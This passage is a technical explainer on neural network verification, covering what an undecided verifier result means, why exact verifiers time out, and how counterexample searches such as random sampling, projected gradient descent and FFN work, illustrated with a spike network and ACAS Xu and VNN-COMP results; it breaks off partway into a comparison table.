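# Searching for counterexamples by simulation when a neural network verifier cannot decide

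## Proved, violated or undecided: the three results of a verification attempt

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a precise statement about a trained network's outputs holds over a whole range of inputs. It may prove the statement, find an input that violates it, or run out of time or memory and stop without an answer. In the third case, engineers commonly turn to simulation, running the network, or the whole system it controls, on many chosen inputs to look for a failure. How much this search establishes, especially when it finds no failure, depends on exactly what the verifier left undecided.

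### Networks and properties

A verifier treats a network as a function. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as y = f(x), where x is the list of input numbers and y is the list of output numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

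A property states that for every input x in a region X, the network's output f(x) meets a condition Y. One example comes from ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, whose networks advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. They take five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and choose among five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Property 3 as requiring that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. The geometry of this encounter defines X. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest output (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), so Y is the condition that the output for "clear of conflict"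 is not the lowest of the five.

The standard property for image classifiers is local robustness. The region contains every image within a small distance of one photograph, and the condition is that the correct label still scores highest.

Neither example mentions how likely any input is. A property covers the freak encounter and the everyday one alike.

### What a verifier can report

Tools use different terms for the same three statuses, and one of these terms, "unsatisfiable" or "unsat", sounds like a failure but means that the property holds. Verifiers usually check whether any input in the region breaks the condition, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable.

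| Status | Meaning | What tools print |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input in the region breaks the condition | holds, safe, unsat |
| Violated | At least one input in the region breaks it | violated, unsafe, sat |
| Undecided | The attempt established neither | unknown, timeout, out of memory |

An input in the region that breaks the condition is a counterexample, and one is enough to violate the property, even if every other input satisfies the condition.

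"Undecided" describes a verification attempt. The property itself is either true or false, and a better tool or a longer run may settle it. The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that Ladner and colleagues describe as a baseline, settled 1,551. α,β-CROWN therefore settled at least 1,613 problems that SuperSimple did not.

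Soundness and completeness are the standard terms for how far to trust a verifier's answers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. Liu and colleagues define a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, an exact verifier would be both, because it would either prove any property or produce a counterexample. Real runs have a time limit, so even an exact verifier can end undecided.

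Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce over the region, but may also include outputs it can't produce. If the whole range meets the condition, so does the network. If part of the range doesn't, either the network violates the condition or the range is too wide to tell. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, calls this a "don't know" state.

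A verifier whose method is sound on paper can also give wrong answers because of how it is implemented. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested five general software verifiers on 912 problems each, with 900 seconds per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and about 3% were wrong, all of them from a single tool. The competition's scoring favours answering "unknown" over guessing. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool would have to guess right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points. But the organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. When tools disagree, they accept the claim of a violation only if its counterexample is confirmed, so a false proof can go undetected if no tool finds a counterexample.

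### The procedure in outline

A project that has a network and a list of properties can work through them as follows:

1. **Attempt a proof.** Run an exact verifier on each property with a time limit. Some properties come back proved, some violated, and some undecided.
2. **Search the undecided properties for counterexamples.** Run the network on inputs chosen to provoke a violation. This search is falsification. If it finds a counterexample, the property becomes violated. If it uses up its budget and finds none, the result is a passing simulation, and the property stays undecided.
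3. **Estimate how often the remainder could fail.** State an input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs are assumed to occur in use. Then bound the failure rate: the probability that an input drawn from that distribution violates the property.

In practice, a verifier can combine these steps. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes VERAPAK, a verifier that keeps a queue of undecided regions. It takes a region from the queue and tries to classify it as safe or unsafe. If that fails, it cuts the region into smaller boxes, searches them for likely counterexamples and puts them back in the queue. The property holds over the full region once every box is proved safe, while a counterexample in any box refutes it. If time runs out first, the tool has still narrowed down where a counterexample could be.

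Estimating a failure rate does not settle the question the verifier left open, which is whether any input violates the property. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, separates worst-case guarantees, which cover even the most extreme input, from probabilistic ones. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to get for complex systems, but they can miss rare events, and they rest on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in practice. It is useful to know that a failure happens less than once in ten thousand uses, but no amount of evidence for that rate proves that the failure never happens.

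### A spike that random inputs miss

A network with one input, three ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show the difference:

g(x) = 1000 [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)]

The property is that g(x) stays below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The three neurons switch on at 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502. Between those points nothing switches, so g is a straight line on each of four pieces:

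| Piece | g(x) on the piece | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | 1000 (x − 0.5) | 1, at x = 0.501 |
| 0.501 to 0.502 | 1000 (0.502 − x) | 1, at x = 0.501 |
| 0.502 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The graph is flat at zero except for one triangular spike of height 1. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of the interval's ends, so the values of g at 0, 0.5, 0.501, 0.502 and 1 are enough to decide whether the property holds. At x = 0.501 the output is 1, so the property is false and 0.501 is a counterexample. Solving g(x) = 0.5 on the two sloping pieces shows that the violations fill an interval of width 0.001, from 0.5005 to 0.5015.

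Suppose someone ignores the formula and runs the network on 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each input misses the bad interval with probability 0.999. All 1,000 miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so more than a third of such test campaigns would pass every test. The outputs in those campaigns would usually be exactly zero, with nothing to suggest a peak of 1 nearby.

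Testing evenly spaced inputs is no safer. A grid of 501 points at steps of 0.002 includes 0.5 and 0.502, where the spike starts and ends, but no point between them. The output is zero at every grid point, so the test would pass every time.

The property is false whatever the input distribution, but this network's failure rate depends on the distribution. The rate is 0.001 under uniform inputs, zero if the inputs always stay below 0.4, and 1 if they all fall between 0.5005 and 0.5015.

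### Why one input refutes and a thousand do not prove

A property is a claim about every input in a region, so a single counterexample disproves it. Checking a counterexample takes little computation, because it only involves confirming that the input lies in the region, running the network on it and looking at the output. VERAPAK therefore runs each candidate on the actual network, so Davis and colleagues can treat its counterexamples as certain however crude the search that suggested them.

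Inputs that pass cannot prove that the property holds, however many are tested. Suppose a network outputs zero on n inputs between 0 and 1. These inputs leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more, and three ReLU neurons can build a spike that fits inside it, as in g, whose spike lies between 0.5 and 0.502. A network with such a spike gives the same outputs on all n inputs as a network that is zero everywhere, yet only the network with the spike violates the property. More inputs shrink the gap but never close it, and a narrower spike only needs larger weights. For the same reason, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) reject statistical testing as sufficient for certification in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete and potentially large input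 space.

The check of the four pieces also ran g at only five inputs, but it used the fact that g is a straight line between them. If the factor 1000 is replaced by 400, the spike peaks at 0.4, and that fact lets the same five inputs prove the property. Testers can also prove a property if they know how steep the network can be. The original g never changes faster than 1,000 units of output per unit of input, so if evenly spaced test inputs less than 0.001 apart all give zero, g cannot reach 0.5 anywhere between them. That spacing takes just over a thousand test inputs in one dimension, and more than 10^15 for a network with five input variables and the same steepness.

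The lower spike also shows how a true property can end up undecided. A crude bounding method computes a range for each neuron separately over the whole region. The ranges for the three ReLU terms are 0 to 0.5, 0 to 0.499 and 0 to 0.498. The method then combines the worst cases as if they could all occur at once, which gives an output range of −399.2 to 399.2. This range is sound because it contains all the true outputs, but it is far too wide to prove that they stay below 0.5.

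Testing every point proves a property when the region is finite. Christensen and colleagues run their networks on every point of a grid of encounter states and store the correct advisory wherever a network gets one wrong, which guarantees the correct advisory at every grid point. They distinguish this from earlier work that proved agreement over continuous boxes, because a grid check alone does not establish what happens between the points.

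Some tools report a property as proved based on sampling. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition entries, samples the network, uses optimisation to look for its most extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" (proved) if the range it has seen excludes a violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool can miss a violation, and these results are labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in its own description. Ladner and colleagues credit SobolBox with 204 correct proofs and list two wrong answers. Despite this decent record, a user who needs a guarantee should treat such a verdict as a simulation that found no violation.

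### The network alone and the system around it

Everything so far concerns a network that receives one input and returns one output. This is called the open-loop setting, and the competition's problems take this form. When a collision-avoidance network is in service, however, its advisory turns the aircraft, and the resulting positions become the network's next input. A closed-loop simulation reproduces that cycle.

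The property changes with the setting. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines safety properties over the whole sequence of states of the system and its surroundings. One example requires that two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A counterexample is a sequence of disturbances, such as the intruder aircraft's manoeuvres, that ends in a near-collision.

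Results do not carry over automatically between the two settings. A network may break Property 3 for one instant and correct itself at the next step, so that the aircraft pass safely. Another network may satisfy Property 3 everywhere and still turn the aircraft the wrong way, because the property forbids only "clear of conflict". When a property is undecided, a million safe encounters may include no input from the region that the verifier failed to settle, because the simulated aircraft visit only the states to which the network's earlier advice and the simulated traffic lead them.

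## Why exact verifiers leave properties undecided

In the last section, a crude bounding method gave the lowered spike (the network g with its factor cut from 1000 to 400) an output range of −399.2 to 399.2, although the true output never exceeds 0.4. Exact verifiers often start from bounds this loose and tighten them by splitting the problem into enough cases to reach an answer. An undecided result usually means that the verifier ran out of time before it finished the cases, but there are other causes, and running it longer does not fix all of them.

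### Branch and bound

The standard procedure is branch and bound. The verifier computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output over a region of inputs. If the bound meets the condition, the property holds throughout that region. If it doesn't, the verifier runs the network on the input that looks most likely to violate the property. If that input is not a counterexample, the verifier splits the region in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

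A split can cut the input region into smaller boxes, as VERAPAK does. It can also fix the sign of one neuron's input. In one case the input is negative and the ReLU outputs zero, and in the other it is positive and passes through unchanged. Either way the neuron is now linear, so the verifier can add it exactly to the other linear terms instead of bounding it separately. Three such splits prove that the lowered spike stays below 0.5:

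| Region of x | Neurons switched on | Upper bound on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | not fixed | 399.2 | split on the first neuron |
| 0 to 0.5 | none | 0 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | first; others not fixed | 399.2 | split on the second neuron |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | first | 0.4 | proved |
| 0.501 to 1 | first and second; third not fixed | 199.6 | split on the third neuron |
| 0.501 to 0.502 | first and second | 0.4 | proved |
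| 0.502 to 1 | all three | 0 | proved |

The first split leaves the bound on the right-hand part at 399.2. If the verifier had timed out then, it would have reported "unknown" with a bound no better than its first one, even though two more splits would have completed the proof. The bound at a timeout is therefore a poor guide to how close the verifier was to an answer.

When the property is false, the procedure can stop early. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give an example with a two-input network in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Their verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which measures how far the output is from breaking the condition. A margin of zero or below is a violation. Over the whole region the bound is −2.1, but this is a false alarm. Splitting the region in half gives a false alarm in each half.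 Of the four quarters, two have a bound of 0.4 and are proved. A third has a bound of −0.3, also a false alarm. The last has a bound of −1.4, and its suspect input does break the property.

Zhang and colleagues then reorder the search so that the regions most likely to contain a counterexample come first. In this example that saves two of the seven bounding steps, and in their experiments it made verification up to 80 times faster. The gain is largest on false properties, because when a property holds, the verifier has to clear every region and the order hardly matters.

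### Why the cases multiply

A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole region needs no split. The others are unstable, and n unstable neurons have up to 2^n combinations of signs. The spike has three neurons and so eight combinations, four of which are impossible because the neurons switch on in a fixed order. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. No verifier could check them all one by one, but a single good bound can rule out an enormous number at once, so the number of cases left depends on how tight the bounds are.

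Splitting the input region also produces exponentially many cases. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2^3072. PyRAT, one of the competition's verifiers, can therefore split the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ones.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". Better algorithms reduce that time. According to the same report, a new technique in α,β-CROWN cut running time by more than half on one kind of control problem. But where each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, halving the running time lets a verifier handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time.

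Researchers do not expect any algorithm to avoid this growth on every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found or ruled out a counterexample quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy every clause. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a version of the construction in which the network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the example clause is false and 0 for every other assignment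 of true and false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, one per clause, so it equals 1 only when every clause is satisfied.

Inputs such as 0.5 could cheat, so the second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each of these terms is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. (An earlier published proof used a condition that every number from 0 to 1 satisfies, so it excluded nothing. The new term repairs this.)

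NP-completeness describes the worst case and does not predict how hard a particular network will be to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas in this way, half of them with a counterexample, and four tools decided all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its form as well as the function it computes. Another benchmark used Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems and the baseline SuperSimple settled 52.

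### Running out of time

Problems that exact verifiers once left undecided can later become solvable, as happened with the ACAS Xu benchmark. The benchmark has 45 networks and ten properties. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Both the algorithms and the hardware had improved, and all three tools used graphics processors.

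Even so, one of these problems took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds and nnenum, another verifier, 67 seconds, and eight of the thirteen tools did not settle it. With a ten-second limit, every tool would have left it undecided. A reported timeout is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tool, the machine and the time limit.

Image classifiers are harder to verify, even after certified training, which adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way. For each network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per property to check 10,000 local-robustness properties, one for each test image. Each property has a radius, which is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale where the full range is 1.

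| Image set and radius | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
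| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at radius 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. A larger radius does not necessarily mean more timeouts, because each network was trained for the radius it was tested at.

These percentages understate the problem because they include images that the network already misclassifies, which are their own counterexamples and take no effort to settle. For the worst-affected network, the 1,433 timeouts are almost 17% of the 8,537 images it classified correctly. Because of these timeouts, the true share of robust images is known only to within a range.

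### Stopping for other reasons

A verifier can also leave a property undecided because it meets something it cannot handle, in which case a longer time limit would not help. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of neural networks and parts of networks written as C programs. The correct answers are known in advance, with 450 programs safe and 462 unsafe, and on average the tools got only 11% right.

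One obstacle is that verifiers do not support every operation a network may use. The verifier Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and entered 11 of the competition's benchmarks. Agate, an early prototype, could not process layers whose output size depends on the input. The software verifiers lack full support for the C mathematics library, which includes functions such as the exponential. Giving them explicit code for those functions improved results only slightly, so the missing functions were not the only difficulty.

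A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. It has to store bounds for the neurons in each region it is working on, and a queue of regions still to be examined. Graphics processors increase memory use by handling many regions at once, and those used in the competition had only 16 or 24 gigabytes. Agate's developer reduced the number of regions processed together for large networks. A verifier that runs out of memory on a property may still be able to decide it with a smaller batch, a machine with more memory or a more compact representation.

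Rounding creates a different difficulty, because computers do not calculate with exact real numbers. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A property can therefore be true of the mathematical network but false of the program that runs it. A verifier that allows for rounding errors has to widen its bounds slightly, and if the property holds by a smaller margin than that, running the verifier longer will not prove it.

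The competition's rules now allow for these borderline cases. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the region and break the condition when the organisers run the network. If the output falls short of breaking the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Earlier rules also allowed a tolerance on the input region, which could make a true property false, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

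### When the solver answers a weaker question

Some solvers can return a verdict that doesn't prove a violation, even though it resembles one. dReal is an SMT solver, a general program for deciding logical formulas that contain arithmetic, and it can handle functions such as cosine. When asked whether any input breaks a condition, it may answer "δ-sat", which means only that such an input exists once the query is relaxed by a small tolerance δ.

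With a tolerance of 0.2, far larger than anyone would use, the query "is there an x with g(x) ≥ 0.5?" is relaxed to g(x) ≥ 0.3. Both the original spike and the lowered spike satisfy the relaxed query at x = 0.501, although the property is false for the first and true for the second. A verifier can return δ-sat for both, so that answer doesn't show whether the property holds. An "unsat" answer is still a proof, because any solution of the original query would also solve the relaxed one.

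Simulation is a natural next step after a δ-sat answer, but a proof assistant is an alternative. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof assistant to check certificates, which are formulas showing that a dynamical system remains stable or stays out of unsafe states. The same undecided answers arise there, although the paper does not study neural network properties.

A language model proposes a certificate, and the program derives the inequalities that the certificate must satisfy. Tests on sampled states reject bad proposals. SMT solvers then get 30 seconds for each inequality they can express. If the result is δ-sat or a timeout, a language-model agent tries to prove the unchanged inequality in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The agent uses Lean's error messages to correct its proof.

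Four solvers failed to decide one example, for three different reasons. The proposed certificate is 1 − x₁² − x₂², and its value must be increasing wherever the system is on the unit circle, so that the state moves back inside. The inequality for this condition contains cos x₁, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal supports cosine but needs finite limits on the variables, and here there are none. cvc5 accepted the query but timed out.

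The agent's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The cosine appears only in a term containing 1 + cos x₁, which is never negative, so the proof can omit that term. The remaining terms add up to at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, and SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. This is good evidence that a property can be provable even when a solver leaves it undecided, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the 81 include only certificates that were proved. If a certificate is false, a Lean proof attempt fails, but the failure doesn't show that the certificate is false. Simulation can refute a property but not prove it. LLM2Cert also benefits from short formulas, whereas an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and is unlikely to allow a shortcut like the one with the cosine.

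### Undecided properties are not a random sample

For the six image classifiers, the fraction of violated properties among those α,β-CROWN decided is not a sound estimate of the fraction among the 2,994 on which it timed out. Subtracting the table's figures shows that it decided about 33,700 properties, excluding misclassified images, and that about a quarter of these were violated.

Time limits tend to leave the harder properties undecided, and difficulty is related to the margin by which a property holds or fails. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that properties far from the point where they switch between true and false are usually easier to decide, although its own experiments found no such pattern for software verifiers. A rough bound is enough to prove that an image is robust by a wide margin, and a quick search finds a counterexample to a badly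 violated property. The undecided properties tend to hold or fail narrowly, and the decided ones give little information about what proportion of them hold.

If a network contains an operation that a verifier doesn't support, the verifier leaves all of that network's properties undecided, whether they are easy or hard. Timeouts are more likely on hard properties, so there is good reason to record the cause of each undecided result rather than pool the two groups.

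Direct evidence on what becomes of undecided properties is scarce, and it points in both directions. One competition benchmark contains 200 robustness properties of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture that language models use. Its designers removed every property that a simple bounding method could prove and every one for which a search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The properties that remained were undecided by both basic methods. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no tool found a single violation. (The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten results on other benchmarks.)

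The competition drew 60 problems from the six certified classifiers, including 18 that had timed out earlier. Tools proved 27 of the 60, found counterexamples to 12 and left 21 open. The results do not identify the 18 earlier timeouts, but the running times suggest that the problems are listed from easy to hard within each network. If so, the tools found counterexamples to 3 of the 18, proved none and left 15 open, so the violation rate among the 18 could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

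Different methods had already been tried on the two sets. A strong search for counterexamples had removed violated properties from the transformer set, leaving many true ones for a better verifier to prove. For the certified classifiers, α,β-CROWN had spent 1,000 seconds on each property in its standard configuration, which removed most of the provable ones. On the same reading of the list, the verifier Vibecheck found a counterexample to each of the three violated properties in under nine seconds. Eighteen problems are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a long verification run can miss violations that another tool finds quickly.

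## How a search for counterexamples works

The simplest searches for a counterexample choose inputs without using earlier outputs. Most searches do use them, and they need the margin, a measure of how close each output came to a violation, to choose the next input.

### Turning a property into a margin

For a classifier, the margin is the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest score among the other labels. If c is the correct label and f_i(x) is the score of label i, then

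m(x) = min over i ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_i(x)]

Suppose an image of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox". "Cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 and "fox" by 3.1, so the margin is the smaller gap, 0.5. If a small change to the image raises "dog" to 4.3 and leaves "cat" at 4.1, the margin becomes −0.2 and the changed image is a counterexample. The search therefore looks for the input in the region with the lowest margin, and stops as soon as it finds one with a margin of zero or below.

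Conditions on several outputs need two more rules. Das, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, write a property as comparisons joined by "and" and "or", each between an output and either another output or a fixed number. The margin of "a > b" is a − b. When "and" joins two comparisons, both must hold, so their joint margin is the minimum of the two margins. When "or" joins them, only one must hold, so the joint margin is the maximum.

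Property 7 of ACAS Xu uses both rules. It requires that the network never advise a strong left (SL) or a strong right (SR). Since the network advises whichever output is lowest, at least one of the other three outputs, "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left (WL) and weak right (WR), must be below both SL and SR:

m = max over j in {COC, WL, WR} of min(SL − j, SR − j)

This simplifies to min(SL, SR) − min(COC, WL, WR). If the outputs are COC 0.2, WL 0.5, WR 0.4, SL 0.3 and SR 0.6, the margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If SL drops to 0.1, the margin is −0.1 and the network advises a strong left.

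Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's files state the condition for a counterexample, which is the negation of the property. This is easy to get backwards. Negation swaps "and" with "or", so local robustness appears as a list of alternatives, and an input is a counterexample if any wrong label scores higher than the correct one.

### Uniform random sampling

The simplest search ignores the margin:

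1. Draw an input uniformly at random from the region.
2. Run the network on it and check the condition.
3. Stop if the condition fails. Otherwise repeat until the budget runs out.

Random sampling works on any network that can be run, even one whose weights are secret. The runs are independent, so many can be done in parallel. If a fraction v of the region's volume violates the property, n independent, uniform samples find a violation with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n, called the detection probability of the search.

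The method fails when v is tiny, which happens easily with several inputs. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs. If the input region is a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the violations fill a smaller cube with sides of 0.01, a sample has to land in the right hundredth of the range on all five inputs, so v is 0.01^5, or 10^−10. A million samples would have a probability of about 0.0001 of hitting the small cube. A 50% chance would require about 7 billion samples, which would take about three weeks at 3,700 network runs a second, roughly the speed of the laptop processor that Das and colleagues used. With only one input, v would be 0.01 and a thousand samples would almost certainly be enough.

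A search that follows the margin can do much better if the margin falls steadily towards the violations. Seven halvings bring a side of length 1 below 0.01, so 35 halvings are enough for all five sides. If 150 samples per halving were enough to reliably choose the right half, the search would need about 5,000 network runs.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of the margin shows how fast the margin changes as each input changes. The software used to train networks already computes gradients, so a search can use them too:

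1. Choose a starting input in the region.
2. Compute the margin and its gradient there.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If any input value has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest end of the range. This is the "projection".
5. Stop if the margin is zero or below. Otherwise return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of steps, restart from another input.

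The number of starts and steps varies widely. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes 10 steps from each of 128 starts, which run in parallel on a graphics processor. One start sets every input to its lowest value, another sets every input to its highest, and the rest are chosen uniformly at random from the search box. The designers of the competition's vision-transformer benchmark took 100 steps from each of 1,000 starts to screen out violated properties.

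Gradient descent can reach a violation from any starting point where the margin slopes down towards one, while random sampling has to land on the violation directly. The chance that gradient descent succeeds therefore depends on the size of the area that slopes towards a violation, and hardly at all on the size of the violating area. If a twentieth of the region slopes that way and the search takes enough steps, the probability that 128 random starts all miss it is 0.95^128, or about 0.001.

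Gradient descent can also settle at a local minimum where the margin is still positive. The usual remedy is to restart from other points, which works if some of them lead elsewhere.

Flat stretches are harder to handle. The spike network g from the first section has the margin 0.5 − g(x), and g is zero on 99.8% of the region. On that part the margin is a constant 0.5, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there never moves. A search that starts between 0.5 and 0.502 has a slope to follow, and small steps will take it to a violation, but a step of 0.01 jumps over the spike.

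The gradient therefore raises the chance of success per start from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. With 128 random starts of 10 steps each, the search succeeds 12% to 23% of the time. Uniform random sampling with the same 1,280 network runs would succeed 72% of the time. On this network, gradient search depends almost entirely on its random starts and wastes most of its other runs.

Some real networks have the same difficulty. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers use the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1 and is flat on both sides of the jump, so its ordinary gradient is useless. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties in that benchmark, Vibecheck to 22 and PyRAT to one. No other tool scored on it. Ladner and colleagues do not say how much the gradient contributed to these results.

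### Sampling that narrows the box

A search can also follow the margin without computing a gradient, by sampling a box of inputs and shrinking it around the best results. FFN, the tool that Das and colleagues built, adapts an optimisation method called RACOS in this way. On an ACAS Xu network it works as follows:

1. Draw 150 inputs uniformly from the current box, which is 30 for each of the five input dimensions.
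2. Run the network on each one, and stop if any of them violates the property.
3. Rank the samples by one output that the property suggests raising or lowering, and label the top few "positive" and the rest "negative".
4. Pick one positive sample and one input dimension at random. Move the sides of the box along that dimension to shut out the negative samples.
5. Repeat with the smaller box until a violation appears, every side is shorter than 10^−6, or the time runs out.

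In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs, one between 4 and 6 and the other between 1 and 5, and its output must stay below 15. Three samples give outputs of 8 at (4, 2), 13 at (5, 4) and 14 at (6, 4). The search keeps (6, 4) and happens to pick the first input. To exclude the other two samples, it raises the lower limit of that input from 4 to 5 and then to 6. A new sample at (6, 5) gives 16, which is a counterexample.

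This method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any type of neuron. But it discards parts of the region on limited evidence. If the box shrinks to exclude a counterexample, the search can find it only by restarting with new random numbers. On the spike network, nearly every sample gives exactly zero, so the ranking is arbitrary and the box shrinks around an arbitrary point.

FFN also guides its search using a single output, whereas the full margin would account for all of them. For property 7, it lowers only SR, although the network also breaks the property by advising a strong left. Even when SR is the right output to lower, lowering it does not help if COC falls faster.

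### FFN on the ACAS Xu benchmark

Das and colleagues tested FFN on the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a budget of 60 seconds per instance (one network paired with one property). They ran it 100 times on each and tabulated the instances in which it found a counterexample in more than 90 runs. There were 43: 36 for property 2, three each for properties 3 and 4, and one for property 8. FFN succeeded in all 100 runs on 42 of them and in 96 runs on the other. (The paper's text gives 43 violations for property 2 alone, but this does not match its own tables.)

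On most instances, FFN was faster than both verifiers it was compared with, nnenum and Neurify, often by a wide margin. On network 2_9, it found a violation of property 2 in half a second on average, against 6 seconds for Neurify and 50 for nnenum. Neurify timed out on two instances that FFN solved in 5 seconds or less. But nnenum was clearly faster than FFN on two others, including the violation of property 8, which nnenum found in 0.1 seconds and FFN in 5.

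Most of these violations were easy to find. For the six violations of properties 3 and 4, the first random input was a counterexample. In 25 of the 43 instances, FFN needed fewer than 150 samples on average, and it draws its first 150 samples uniformly at random. So the experiment is good evidence for trying a quick search on ACAS Xu, but weaker evidence for the narrowing method. The harder instances test that method better. On network 1_6, for example, FFN used about 70,000 samples and 19 seconds on average to find a violation of property 2.

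A search that finds nothing leaves the property undecided. In four of the 100 runs on network 1_6, FFN found no counterexample although one exists. It also found none for property 1 on any of the 45 networks, where nnenum proved that none exist. FFN's output looks the same in both cases. Das and colleagues write that if FFN stops without finding a counterexample, "one cannot guarantee the absence of any falsifying input".

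### Searches since FFN

The closest successor to FFN in the 2026 competition is SobolBox, which grew out of an earlier project that one of FFN's authors supervised. It begins with a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the region more evenly than random ones. It then picks out the areas with the most extreme outputs and refines them with two optimisers, one that moves a swarm of points through the region and one that improves a single point locally. Finally, it searches for violations near the best points.

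Most other current tools combine a search with a verifier. SuperSimple, the competition's baseline, runs projected gradient descent and then tries to prove the property with simple bounds. It and SobolBox ran on the same type of machine without a graphics processor, so their results give a rough comparison between gradient search and derivative-free search:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Known violations | Found by SobolBox | Found by SuperSimple |
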